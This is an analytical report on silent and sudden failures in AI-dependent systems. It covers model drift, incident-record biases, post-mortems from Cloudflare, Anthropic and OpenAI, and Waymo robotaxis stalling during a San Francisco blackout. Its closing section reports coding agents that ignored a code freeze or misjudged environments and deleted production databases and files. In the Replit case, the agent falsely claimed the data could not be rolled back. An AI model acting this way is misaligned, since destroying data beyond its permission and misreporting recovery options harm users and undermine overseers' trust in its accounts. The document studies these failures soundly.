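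The evidence on the value of such alerts has also changed. In 2021, Wong and colleagues wrote that no early-warning system for sepsis had reliably improved patients' outcomes. A later review, *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments*, combined 18 studies and found a 19% lower risk of death where emergency departments used alerts. This is an association, and it doesn't show what the alerts would have achieved on wards full of COVID-19 patients, but it suggests that switching off a sepsis model may harm patients.

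Slow drift can also produce extra false alerts. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* applied a sepsis model trained on patients from 2008–2010 to patients from 2017–2019. Per 100 patients, the model missed one more case of sepsis and raised seven more false alarms than it had in the earlier period. The decline took most of a decade, so a hospital could have found it in a yearly review.

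### Forecasting demand in the same weeks

Demand forecasts have a similar weakness, because they usually assume that the near future will resemble the recent past. Suppose a planner had used the hospital figures to predict each week's patient numbers by averaging the previous four weeks. Up to the week of the first case, every prediction would have been within 4% of the true number. For the week starting 14 days after it, the prediction would have been 41% too high, and three weeks later it would still have been 9% too high.

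A forecast that repeated the previous week's number would have been 25% too high at 14 days, but only 3% too high a week later. Averaging over a shorter period helps after a sudden shift because the old conditions drop out of the average sooner, but in normal times it makes the forecast follow random fluctuations. The same trade-off applies to a shop that forecasts sales from earlier weeks. An average of earlier years would have been no better in spring 2020, because none of those years included a lockdown.

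Forecasters learn the true number within a week, but a sepsis model's developers have to wait longer, especially when the hospital is overwhelmed, because someone has to establish which patients had sepsis.

### Silent failures in the records

Estimates of how many failures are silent depend heavily on where the records come from. *Compound AI System Reliability* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) collected 150 incident reports from systems with several AI components and classed 51% as silent. These took an average of 4.2 days to discover, compared with 12 minutes for crashes. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) classed 53% of 36 verifiable public incidents as silent.

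These similar percentages only weakly support each other. Bajaj chose the incidents individually, included an accounting system that long predates modern AI, and defined some categories so that every failure in them is silent. Paul and Nandy used a convenience sample, and at least one of their examples can't be right as described. They say a strict comparison failed because 0.85 had become 0.85000000000000001, but in the usual number format, computers store both numbers as the same value.

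All 156 incidents in Ranganathan and colleagues' study have an HTTP error code, so the data exclude any fluent wrong answers that the platform returned with a success code. Chen and colleagues' broader records do include such cases. In 14.5% of their severe incidents, the model ran successfully but the output was invalid.

Even an incident log that accurately records every failure staff notice can underestimate silent failures. Suppose the wholesaler's system has 100 crashes and 100 silent wrong payments in a year. If staff notice 95 of the crashes and 30 of the wrong payments, the log will contain 125 incidents, of which only 24% are silent, although the true share is half. The average time to discovery will also be too low, because it leaves out the failures that nobody discovers.

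### Status pages and their counting rules

Operators decide how their status pages count outages. Chu and colleagues explain that OpenAI and others treat a minute of partial outage as 0.3 minutes of full outage. Under this rule, the 1,675 minutes of partial outage on Anthropic's API between July 2023 and August 2024 count as 502 minutes, although customers in the affected group lost the service for the whole time.

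Averages can also hide failures. OpenAI says on its status page that its availability figures combine all subscription tiers, models and types of error, and that individual customers may have a different experience. If one model with 2% of the traffic failed completely, the traffic-weighted average would fall by only two percentage points. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) notes that a service can be nominally available but still fail its users by returning wrong status codes, empty error messages or fields that change.

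The number of incidents also depends on how researchers count them. Wu's registry contains 5,291 status reports published by 17 developers of large general-purpose models. After Wu merged duplicates, 3,085 incidents remained, of which 709 were disruptions relevant to software developers that lasted between one and 24 hours. Reporting habits also affect the count, so a provider that conscientiously reports small problems will look worse than one that doesn't.

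Chu and colleagues acknowledge that their data reflect the operators' choices, but argue that large outages are hard to hide because users complain publicly. That argument is reasonable for outages but much less reassuring about their causes, since only 6.15% of the reports included a later explanation of what had gone wrong.

Users' own reports can fill some gaps, but they have a different bias because people are most likely to report failures that keep them from working. This is also why the bug reports behind Iannillo and colleagues' fault tests contain so many permanent faults. *Why Does the LLM Stop Computing* (2026) collects 705 failures reported by people who run or adapt the open models DeepSeek, Llama and Qwen. According to Paul and Nandy, 45.7% of these failures came from the surrounding software and hardware rather than from the models.

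### Missing near misses

A near miss is a shock that could have caused a failure but didn't, for example because a fallback worked. Near misses rarely enter incident records. Paul and Nandy included only incidents that affected users or triggered a call to an engineer on duty. Ranganathan and colleagues left out lower-severity incidents, and Chen and colleagues studied the causes of severe incidents only. These choices make the analysis manageable, but they exclude most of the cases where the protections worked.

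An incident log that omits near misses can't be used to calculate how often a sudden shift leads to failure. Ten failures after 20 traffic surges would be alarming, while ten after 2,000 might be acceptable, but the log would contain ten entries in both cases. Bing's January record is more useful because it includes every surge above a set threshold, even when users noticed little.

Outside monitoring can reveal other events that never appear in an incident log. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) sent tiny requests every hour for more than four months to 189 model endpoints (network addresses where customers can use a model) at ten providers. It recorded the probabilities each model assigned to possible replies and looked for lasting changes, which would suggest that the provider had altered the model or the software that runs it. It found 11 likely changes across 71 endpoints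 at one provider, Chutes.

At GPT-4.1's prices, monitoring one endpoint this way would cost about $0.14 a year. The method can't show whether a change made the answers worse, but it would give the wholesaler a date on which to start checking its payments.

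## Case reports of configuration changes and maintenance

Post-mortems, the reports that some operators publish to explain an incident, can show how a small change grows into a large failure, which incident counts rarely do. Post-mortems of three cases, at Cloudflare, Anthropic and OpenAI, trace how routine infrastructure work affected users.

### Cloudflare, 18 November 2025

Cloudflare's network carries traffic between websites and their visitors and filters out attacks. One filter uses a machine-learning model to give each request a bot score, which estimates whether a person or a program sent it. Websites can block requests based on the score. The model needs a file listing its features, the request traits it uses to compute the score. A database query rebuilt this file every five minutes, and Cloudflare sent each version to its whole network to keep up with new bots.

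At 11:05 UTC, Cloudflare engineers changed a database's permissions to allow finer control over access (Cloudflare, 2025). A query used to list features looked up a table's columns without specifying which database the table was in. It had previously returned only one set of columns, but after the change it also returned columns from the underlying tables, so it listed features more than once.

The software that reads the file reserves memory for at most 200 features. The model normally used about 60, but the new file had more than 200. (Cloudflare says the file doubled in size, which would give only 120 features. Either it grew more than threefold or it already contained features the model didn't use, and Cloudflare doesn't explain which.)

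Cloudflare was moving customers from an old proxy (the program that handles each request) to a new one, and the two then failed in different ways.

| | New proxy | Old proxy |
|---|---|---|
| Response to the file | Crashed | Kept running and gave every request a bot score of zero |
| What visitors saw | An error page | The normal page, or a block if the site had a rule against bots |
| Sites affected | Those whose traffic passed through the bot filter | Those that used the bot score in their rules |
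| Kind of failure | Explicit | Silent |

The old proxy failed silently because its score of zero looked like an ordinary score. Sites with rules against bots blocked many real people, and a count of server errors would have missed these blocks. Sites that didn't use the score were unaffected. At 13:05, engineers switched two internal services to the old proxy because the damage there was smaller.

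An automated test had detected trouble at 11:31, but engineers first suspected a DDoS attack, in which an attacker floods a service with traffic from many machines. The errors came and went, which is unusual for an internal fault. The permission change was reaching the database machines gradually, and only machines that already had it produced bad files, so every five minutes the network received either a good file or a bad one and recovered or failed accordingly. Cloudflare had also seen a series of large attacks in the preceding weeks. By coincidence, its status page, which runs entirely on other companies' equipment, went down at the same time.

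At 13:37, engineers became confident that the feature file had caused the outage. They stopped producing new files, distributed an old one and restored most traffic by 14:30. The remaining services took until 17:06 to recover. Meanwhile, retries and a backlog of login attempts overloaded the customer dashboard for another 50 minutes. The outage had already locked many customers out of the dashboard, because its login page relied on another Cloudflare product that was down. Cloudflare's repair plan, *Code Orange* (2025), adds that security controls kept engineers from some of the tools they needed.

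The outage probably affected ChatGPT as well. OpenAI (2025) attributes about three hours of errors on its websites that morning to a faulty configuration at a networking provider. OpenAI doesn't name the provider, but the times match Cloudflare's outage. ChatGPT's mobile apps and the API kept working.

Cloudflare identifies two points where better software could have contained the failure. The program that read the file could have switched to tested default values, and the proxy could have let traffic through with a rough classification when the bot filter failed. Sending the file to a few servers first would also have helped, because it went to every server at once even though the permission change that altered it was gradual.

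### Anthropic, August and September 2025

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three bugs that made Claude models' answers worse without causing an outage. On 5 August, some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 started going to servers configured for an upcoming version with a one-million-token context window. In late August, Anthropic introduced a second bug through a misconfiguration and a third through new code for choosing the next token.

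A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the server picks one. The misconfiguration occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should have been very unlikely. The third bug was in a compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for the chips. It affected a fast, approximate method of finding the most probable tokens, which sometimes returned completely wrong results. A workaround that engineers had added in December 2024 for a different problem hid the bug until they removed the workaround, believing they had fixed that problem. The bug then appeared and disappeared depending on factors such as whether debugging tools were running.

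Some users who asked questions in English got answers containing Thai or Chinese characters, and some received code with obvious syntax errors. Misrouted requests only got worse answers. Bing deliberately lowers its search quality when load is high, but Anthropic says it never does this with its models, which would rule out a planned reduction as the cause of what users saw.

The routing bug initially affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, a routine change to Anthropic's load balancing sent more requests to the wrong servers, and the share reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message misrouted. The share peaked at 0.18% for Sonnet 4 requests made through Amazon's cloud service.

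These figures count requests that reached the wrong servers. Anthropic doesn't report how many of the answers were wrong. The averages understate the harm to some users because the routing was "sticky": follow-up messages tended to go to the same server. Suppose 100 users send 50 messages each, and 0.8% of the 5,000 messages, or 40, go to the wrong server. If misrouting were random, about 33 users would have at least one misrouted message. If routing were perfectly sticky, a single user could have all 40 and find the service broken.

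Complaints began in early August, but at first they looked like the usual variation in feedback. Anthropic opened an investigation in late August and reversed the misconfiguration on 2 September. On 4 September, it deployed the routing fix, 30 days after the routing bug appeared, and removed the new token-selection code from one model. It removed that code from another model on 12 September. Anthropic's status report *Model output quality* (2025) marks the incident as resolved on 17 September.

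Anthropic normally checks changes with benchmarks, safety tests, manual spot checks and early releases to small "canary" groups. It says these checks missed the bugs for several reasons. The evaluations were noisy, and Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. The three bugs also overlapped and had different symptoms on different platforms, so users' reports seemed to contradict one another.

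Some arithmetic shows how hard such a fault is to see in an average. Suppose the wrong servers lower accuracy from 80% to 70%. If they receive 0.8% of requests, overall accuracy falls by 0.08 percentage points. On a test with 1,000 questions, the standard error (the typical size of chance variation) is

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 1000) ≈ 0.013

or 1.3 points, so the fall would be invisible. Even with 16% of requests misrouted, it would be only 1.6 points. Running the same test separately on each type of server would reveal the full 10-point gap, about five times its standard error. A test that bypassed the live routing would find nothing.

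Anthropic promised to run more sensitive evaluations continuously on live systems. It also added a check for unexpected characters, which should catch a repeat of the misconfiguration but not misrouted requests whose answers look normal.

Even so, answers got worse again the following spring. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, from April 2026, attributes this to three product changes. On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning to shorten waits. Another change was meant to delete Claude's earlier reasoning once, after an idle hour, but from 26 March a bug made it keep doing so on every turn. On 16 April, Anthropic added an instruction to write shorter replies, which made Claude worse at coding.

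The first change was a deliberate trade-off, which Anthropic reversed after users objected. The bug in the second got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of tests and use by Anthropic's own staff. The third, an instruction, had gone through weeks of internal testing, but scores dropped by 3% on one evaluation in a broader set run later. Anthropic reversed or fixed all three changes by 20 April, and now plans longer trial periods and gradual rollouts for changes that could make the models less capable.

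### OpenAI, 21 November 2023

An older case involved a database rather than a model. According to OpenAI's *Elevated Errors on API and ChatGPT*, maintenance caused both of the database's read replicas to fail at once. Read replicas are copies that answer lookups to reduce the load on the primary database.

The database supported a service that checked users' identities and let OpenAI's internal services identify themselves to one another. Requests that needed the replicas failed even if the models were working. ChatGPT's failure rate peaked at 75%. During the outage, OpenAI said direct requests to the models through its API were minimally affected.

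The failures lasted from 1:48 to 5:21 p.m. Pacific time. IsDown's *Elevated Errors on API and ChatGPT* (2023), a time-stamped copy of the status updates, shows that OpenAI published its first notice after 21 minutes and said five minutes later that it had identified the issue. Engineers then tried and failed to revive the replicas and to start replacements in other regions. Service recovered after the database provider helped them bring two new replicas online in the same region.

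The table compares how long the three companies took, counting from when each failure began.

| | Operator noticed | Operator identified the cause | Main repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloudflare | 3 minutes | 2 hours 9 minutes | 3 hours 2 minutes |
| OpenAI | 21 minutes or less | 26 minutes or less | 3 hours 33 minutes |
| Anthropic (routing bug) | About three weeks | 30 days or less | 30 days |

Both outages were obvious within minutes. Cloudflare then spent most of the time finding the fault, while OpenAI spent most of it on the repair. Better diagnostic tools would have helped OpenAI little, because it needed working replicas.

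Two replicas protect against independent failures. If each is down 1% of the time and they fail independently, both are down only 0.01% of the time. Maintenance that affects both at once removes this protection. OpenAI therefore promised to keep spare capacity running during maintenance and to have a recovery plan ready before each job.

A similar failure happened on 19 July 2026. OpenAI (2026) reports that cloud maintenance made one regional replica unavailable, and the remaining capacity could not handle the load. Slow and failed lookups then made caches less effective, which increased the load on other services. Automatic failover moved too little traffic to other regions, so protective software started refusing requests. Engineers redirected traffic by hand, and service returned to normal after about 57 minutes.

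Servicing one replica at a time does not prevent overload unless the remaining replicas have enough spare capacity. If two replicas share the work equally and each is 60% busy, taking one offline leaves the other with 120% of the work it can handle.

Another database problem two days later did less damage. According to OpenAI (2026), the problem blocked new logins for two short periods, but people who had already signed in could keep using ChatGPT.

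### Checking internal files like outside input

After the November outage, Cloudflare decided to check the configuration files it generates as strictly as it checks user input. Its software had already checked the number of features in the faulty file against the limit, but the new proxy had no way to handle a failed check, so it crashed. A simple rule against duplicate features would probably have stopped the file before it left the database.

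Checks like this are easy to run, but they catch only the errors that someone thought to describe. A configuration can also be valid on its own but not work with the software that receives it. OpenAI (2026) reports that on 25 July 2026 a configuration update was incompatible with the version of an internal service then in use, and the resulting failures disrupted ChatGPT, the API and the coding agent Codex.

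Microsoft developed a more thorough check after two outages in October 2025 at Azure Front Door, its service for delivering web traffic. In *Azure Front Door*, Tiwari, Srivastava and Chawla (2025) describe a process called Food Taster that runs on every server and loads each new configuration before the processes that carry traffic do. If the configuration crashes Food Taster, the other processes never load it. Every server has to run this extra process, which does no work for customers and can't detect problems that appear only under real traffic.

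### Staged rollout

In a staged rollout, an operator releases a change to a small part of a system and continues only if nothing breaks. Cloudflare already released new software this way, but it sent configuration changes to 90% of its servers within seconds, partly to respond quickly to attackers. It now releases most of its own configuration changes gradually too, using a system called Snapstone that monitors the network and reverses changes that cause trouble (Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2026)).

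A staged rollout can contain a fault only if the fault appears before the rollout finishes. On 29 October 2025, a bad configuration at Azure Front Door passed the health checks at every stage because the crash came later, during a clean-up task, when the configuration had already spread worldwide.

Microsoft has since changed the software so that such a fault should show within ten seconds at each stage, and it has lengthened the waits between stages. As a result, the time a customer's change took to reach every server rose from 5–10 minutes to about 45, a long wait for a customer trying to block an attacker. Tiwari and colleagues expected to shorten this delay once Food Taster was in place, and Microsoft later reported that it had completed the repairs to this part of the system.

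Staff can also bypass the stages. In the other Azure outage, on 9 October, the protection system had blocked a bad configuration, but engineers bypassed that system during a manual clean-up. The configuration then spread and reduced availability, mainly in Europe and Africa.

Silent failures are also hard to detect in a small first stage. If a service handles 80 requests a second and sends 1% of them to a trial version, that version receives 480 requests in ten minutes. Someone will notice a crash almost immediately, but if the trial version mishandles 0.8% of its requests, as happened at first with Anthropic's routing bug, only about four will be affected, and nobody will know unless someone checks the answers.

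The delay from staging a change matters most when the change closes a security hole. On 5 December 2025, Cloudflare was gradually introducing protection against a newly disclosed flaw in React, a popular framework for building websites. An internal testing tool couldn't handle the change, so engineers turned the tool off with a system that updated every server within seconds. Cloudflare (2025) reports that this triggered an old bug and caused errors for customers who accounted for about 28% of its web traffic. This time only the old proxy failed. Cloudflare had decided after the November outage to stage such changes, but hadn't finished the work.

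Security patching sped up in November 2026. Walker (2026) explains in *Why the internet suddenly broke all at once* that organisations were making more changes that could cause outages because they were rushing to close flaws before attackers could exploit them with AI. Most of the systems that failed that month ran services such as banking, flights and email, and were not AI systems.

### Quick rollback

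Rolling back a change is quick if the operator knows which change to undo. Cloudflare ended its December outage in 25 minutes, but in November it first had to find the cause. Anthropic had to separate three overlapping bugs.

Tools for undoing changes can also have faults. In December, Cloudflare's engineers turned off the testing tool with a "kill switch", which is meant to disable troublesome rules quickly. The switch had worked in earlier incidents, but nobody had used it on that type of rule before.

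An automated system can also reapply a bad change. OpenAI reversed the incompatible configuration of 25 July after about 51 minutes, but a bug in its deployment system prevented it from properly blocking that configuration. About an hour and a half later, an automated deployment applied the configuration again and caused a second outage, which lasted 34 minutes.

A disruption may continue after its cause has been fixed. When the main process crashed on Azure's servers, reloading hundreds of thousands of configurations took about 4.5 hours. OpenAI's services were disrupted on 23 July 2026, when a provider's network maintenance spread to more devices than intended. According to OpenAI (2026), the provider reversed the change, but its automatic DDoS defences then started dropping traffic in other regions. The disruption lasted nearly seven hours, including this second wave. OpenAI doesn't say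 what triggered the defences, though they may have misclassified the returning traffic as an attack.

Some maintenance can't be rolled back. In 2023, OpenAI's engineers knew what had broken, but they couldn't restore the replicas by reversing the work.

### A last-known-good copy

Under Cloudflare's new rules, software that can't read an update keeps using the last-known-good copy, which is the most recent configuration that worked. Cloudflare calls this "fail stale". If no such copy is available, the bot filter fails open and lets all traffic through. Some bots would get past it, but the websites would stay up.

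Failing open would be a bad choice for a login system. Cloudflare Access, which controls who can reach companies' internal applications, failed closed in November. People who couldn't log in saw an error page, and none reached the applications.

The risk of using old data depends on how fast the data go out of date. An hour-old bot file is probably almost as good as a new one, but an hour-old list of staff with access could let in someone the company had just dismissed. The wholesaler might accept yesterday's exchange rate for a small invoice but not for a large one.

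A rollback also fails if the saved configuration is faulty. Azure's bad configuration passed every stage on 29 October, so the system saved it as the last-known-good version. Microsoft has since made it easier for engineers to return to any earlier saved version. It also runs some of its own critical services on a day-old configuration, which gives faults a day to appear elsewhere but delays useful changes.

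Customers can prepare fallbacks as well. Krebs on Security (2025) lists questions for companies that worked around the Cloudflare outage, including who approved their emergency routing changes and whether any had become permanent. A hurried workaround is another untested configuration change, and a site that bypasses Cloudflare loses Cloudflare's protection.

### Changes that did no harm

Post-mortems can't show how often the same change does no harm, because harmless changes tend to go unnoticed. Cloudflare's permission change, for example, would have been harmless if the query had specified the database.

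Cloudflare reports that the system that runs its customers' programs started more than 50 deployments in a single week in April 2026, or about 2,600 a year at that rate. If one of these caused an outage each year, the risk per deployment would be about 0.04%. But neither of the 2025 outages came from such a deployment. The risk of the configuration changes that Cloudflare used to send everywhere at once is unknown, because the company gives no comparable count of them.

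Post-mortems can also describe the failure itself incompletely. OpenAI says that only the read replicas failed in 2023, but it also says that it later confirmed why the primary database had failed.

The case reports are also weak evidence that the remedies work. Cloudflare says that its completed repairs would have prevented both of its outages. This is plausible, because the engineers designed the repairs for those outages, but it is little evidence of how the system would handle an unfamiliar fault. Cloudflare could at least test its claim by feeding the old faulty file to the new system and publishing the result.

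OpenAI wrote in 2023 that maintenance must not cause widespread outages, but the loss of a replica during maintenance disrupted ChatGPT again in 2026. Anthropic's improved evaluations did not detect the decline in Claude Code. The earlier remedies were evidently incomplete, though they may still have prevented other failures.

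## Case reports of vehicles and agents that met an unexpected obstacle

The failures at Cloudflare, Anthropic and OpenAI mostly began with changes that the companies or their suppliers had made. Self-driving cars and software agents also meet obstacles that their operators didn't create, and must stop, ask for help or carry on. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, many cars from one company stopped and waited for help. In other cases, software agents carried on and deleted data.

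### The San Francisco blackout of 20 December 2025

On a Saturday afternoon, a substation fire cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, which Fortune puts at nearly a third of the utility's customers there. Many traffic lights went dark. Waymo, a sister company of Google, operated about 1,000 driverless taxis in the city, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies*.

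Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, and sometimes a car also asks a remote worker to confirm that it can go. The worker advises the car but doesn't steer it, and the car stays where it is until the advice arrives. In its first account, *Autonomously navigating the real world*, Waymo says that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But they sent so many requests at once that a backlog formed, and some cars added to the congestion while they waited.

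Two filings with the California Public Utilities Commission, which oversees driverless taxi services, give more detail. Waymo (2026) filed the first in January. The city's transport agency replied in February, also on behalf of the police, fire and emergency departments, with *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026). The table combines the times in both filings with the utility's times, as reported by Smart Cities Dive.

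| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 1:09 p.m. | The main outage begins |
| 2:20 p.m. | Firefighters reach the substation, where a Waymo car is blocking traffic |
| About 3 p.m. | The outage peaks, and Waymo starts recalling cars because its own facilities have lost power |
| About 5 p.m. | Requests for confirmation rise far above normal |
| 5:14 p.m. | An ambulance sets out, and a stopped Waymo car delays it by 40 minutes |
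| 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends its taxi service |
| 6–8 p.m. | Reports of trouble with driverless cars reach their peak |

The requests surged around nightfall, almost four hours after the outage began. Waymo didn't say in its filing whether darkness contributed.

Waymo counted 1,593 stops of at least two minutes among the 829 cars that drove in the affected area. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority writes of more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but that figure counts stops rather than cars. More than 96% of the stops ended when the car drove on by itself. In at least 63 cases, someone had to retrieve the car. Waymo points out that some stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion, so the total overstates the effect of the dark signals. The total also doesn't measure how long the streets were blocked, because a two-minute stop and an hour-long stop each count once.

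The city identified 42 incidents involving driverless cars that afternoon and evening, compared with six on the previous Saturday. It considers this an undercount because its staff were busy with the emergency. Dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for emergency services 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on these calls, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. The mayor texted Waymo's chief executive five times in three hours with the locations of stuck cars, according to Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages*.

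### When every car asks at once

Remote operators serve a shared queue, so their load can be calculated in the same way as a server's. Suppose a company has 4,000 cars and 40 remote operators (all numbers here are invented). Each request takes 30 seconds, so the operators can clear 80 a minute. On a normal day, each car needs help about once every 100 minutes, which adds up to 40 requests a minute. The cars need help independently of one another, so their requests rarely bunch together. The standard deviation is about √40, or six, so even 60 requests in a minute would be unusual, and the operators appear to have plenty of spare capacity.

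Then the power fails, and each car sends a help request every 20 minutes. Requests now arrive at 200 a minute and are answered at 80 a minute, so the backlog grows by 120 a minute. After ten minutes, 1,200 requests are waiting, each from a car stopped in the street, and the last one will wait 1,200/80, or 15 minutes.

In practice, the backlog would grow a little more slowly, because a waiting car sends no new requests. It would level off at 2,400 waiting cars, or 60% of the fleet, because the other 1,600 would send only 80 requests a minute, as many as the operators could answer. Each waiting car would then wait half an hour for an answer. Hiring 20 more operators would still leave 1,600 cars waiting, but if each car sent requests only a third as often, the original 40 operators could keep up.

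Human backup that is large enough to handle independent problems can therefore fail when one event affects every car. The same event may also overload the phone line that emergency services use to report the problem, as happened in San Francisco.

A stop that is safe for one car may be unsafe when several cars stop together. Other drivers can usually get around a single stopped car, but one resident told Fortune that five Waymos were crowding the intersection outside his apartment and that his driver had to swerve through them to pick him up.

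The order in which operators answer cars also matters. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, a comment for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, Smith notes that some robotaxis were blocking others. He suggests that a system that treats each car as independent may struggle to release them in the right order. If four cars are stuck behind a fifth, answering those four first takes two minutes of operators' time without getting any of them moving.

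Smith calls his explanations speculation. He also considered a loss of wireless contact, which other experts suspected at the time. Waymo mentions only the backlog in its accounts. A loss of contact would need a different remedy, because extra operators would still be unable to reach the cars.

Philip Koopman, a specialist in self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune that this was an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. He thought Waymo should have suspended service as soon as the cars had trouble. An earlier suspension would probably have helped, but suspending rides doesn't take the cars off the streets. The city received most of the reports after Waymo had stopped taking passengers, when many cars still had to reach a depot or a parking space.

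During an earlier emergency, in June 2025, San Francisco's dispatchers had already spent 38 minutes on five calls to Waymo's hotline without getting an effective response. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the federal road safety agency, told Axios that the blackout was "not an edge case", because California often loses power.

Elon Musk said that Tesla's robotaxis were unaffected, but they had human drivers on board, so his statement is not evidence that Tesla's software would have performed better.

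### What Waymo and California changed

Waymo has added an alert for sudden increases in its cars' requests for help at dark traffic signals, and it can now mark a region as blacked out. A Waymo manager said at a city hearing in March 2026 that cars in such a region no longer need to ask for help at these signals (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*).

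Cars can ask for confirmation less often during a power outage without becoming less careful. Suppose a car's software mistakes a working signal for a dark one once in 10,000 crossings, and that one signal in 10,000 is dark on an ordinary day. (These numbers are invented too.) A signal that looks dark is then actually dark only about half the time, so it makes sense to ask a person. If half the signals in a district have lost power, the same reading is correct 99.99% of the time. The car still has to judge whether the intersection is clear, but it no longer needs a person to confirm that the signal is dark.

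At the hearing, Waymo accepted responsibility for gaps in communication and described a new system for handling the most urgent problems first. It declined to disclose how long its cars had blocked traffic or how many remote operators it has for each car. Without these figures, outsiders can't calculate how large a surge its staff could handle.

Regulators have acted on some of the problems. The California DMV announced in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) that companies must answer emergency services within 30 seconds and direct their cars out of an emergency zone within two minutes of an official message. The department can now limit a company's fleet size or the weather in which it operates. Before, it could only suspend or revoke a permit. The emergency provisions took effect on 1 July 2026, according to Digital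 Policy Alert's *Autonomous vehicle regulations establishing oversight and enforcement requirements*.

The new rules also require companies to report immobilised cars and say whether several stopped at once. But the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) defines an immobilised car as one that someone has to retrieve or drive away, on the spot or remotely. More than 96% of the December stops would not meet this definition, including any in which a car blocked a street for half an hour and then drove on by itself. The utilities commission does include these stops in its separate count of two-minute stops, but Waymo treats those reports as confidential and released the December total voluntarily.

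San Francisco asked the commission to require emergency plans that scale with fleet size, and to test them in joint exercises. The commission's proposed decision that September, *Track 1A Decision* (2026), deals instead with exemptions, permits, operating areas and airports. SB 1246, a bill in the California Legislature, proposed that companies clear a car from a traffic lane within five minutes if it is driveable, or within 30 if it needs towing.

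On 4 July 2026, heavy traffic after a fireworks display stranded dozens of Waymo's cars, and some ran out of power, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026). Many people nearby also lost phone service. A map of blacked-out districts would not have freed the cars. Koopman told the station that Waymo has only a few dozen remote assistants, too few to free 100 cars at once.

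On 18 November, a storm flooded parts of the city. *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street* (Barmann, 2026) describes a car that stopped in front of water spouting from a manhole and blocked one of the few passable lanes. Waymo paused its service that day after several cars had caused traffic jams (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*). Five days later, it paused service before the next storms arrived (Barmann, 2026, *Monday Morning Headlines*). Pausing in advance is closer to what Koopman had recommended, but it works only for shocks that can be forecast, unlike an earthquake, which would catch the whole fleet on the road.

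### Cars that carried on

In the same month, California barred Waymo's cars from its freeways, effective 11 November, for the opposite mistake. Three had driven into an active construction closure on Highway 101, and another had apparently tried to get around a police traffic break, in which officers slow or hold back traffic. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports that similar incidents in May had already led to restrictions and corrective measures. Waymo stressed that the incidents near the Highway 101 site involved no collisions or injuries (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*).

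There is no evidence that the changes Waymo made after the blackout caused these incidents. But the incidents show why it would be risky to fix the December problem simply by making cars more willing to proceed. A car that enters a construction zone could kill a worker, which is worse than delaying other people by waiting too long at a dark signal.

### Agents that deleted data

The best-known case of a software agent that carried on instead of stopping happened in July 2025. Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application by giving written instructions to an agent from the coding platform Replit, and he described the project in public posts as it went along. He had declared a code freeze, telling the agent to change nothing without his permission. The agent still ran a command that wiped the live database, which held records on about 1,200 executives and a similar number of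 companies.

The agent later wrote that its database queries had come back empty and that it had "panicked". It could delete the data because its development work was not separated from the production database, which the live application used. The freeze existed only as text in the conversation. The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback could not restore the data, but he tried one anyway and it worked.

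Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion and said it should never have been possible. Replit began automatically separating development databases from production ones, and announced work on a mode that lets the agent plan without changing anything.

A similar case in July 2026 had a worse outcome. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame"), reports that Claude Opus 5 mistook a production environment for a test environment and destroyed the database. Backups restored only part of the data. The developer had given the agent unrestricted rights. Wiping a test database is often harmless because developers can rebuild it.

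In April 2026, Jer Crane, the founder of the software company PocketOS, said that an agent had erased three months of customer data in nine seconds. *« C'est entièrement la faute de ce type »* (Baba Aissa, 2026) reports that Crane blamed the coding tool Cursor and the Claude Opus model, among others, while many people online blamed Crane. The failure required both an agent that issued the command and a system that accepted it, just as the wholesaler's failure required both an old parser and a new file type.

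An agent can also misjudge what a command will affect. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* describes an allegation that the coding agent Claude Code deleted 48,000 files in 103 seconds. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* identifies the obstacle as a junction, which looks like an ordinary folder but points to another folder elsewhere on the disk. A program that deletes everything inside a junction can delete the original files. At the alleged average rate of about 466 files a second, a user who stopped the agent after ten seconds would already have lost more than 4,600 files.

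Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* collects 188 cases in which agents caused damage without an attacker. Cyera sells protection for data and AI systems. Like other incident records, its collection can't show how common such damage is.

### Logs and the agent's own explanation

The agents in the Replit and Opus 5 cases admitted fault, and the PocketOS agent later apologised, according to *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized* (Mallett, 2026). These statements are weak evidence of why the deletions happened.

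A complete log can show which replies an agent received, which command it sent, which credentials it used and when the data disappeared. If the agent is asked to explain the command afterwards, often by someone angry, the model writes its answer from the conversation so far. The reason it gives can be plausible whether or not that reason influenced the command.

In the Replit case, a log could confirm whether the queries really came back empty before the deletion, but not whether the agent "panicked", a word people use for their own mistakes. The agent also claimed that a rollback would not work, which Lemkin checked and found to be false.

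Someone who believes the story that the agent panicked might add an instruction to stay calm, but looking at the agent's credentials would lead them to remove its ability to alter the live database.

### Stopping too readily and carrying on too readily

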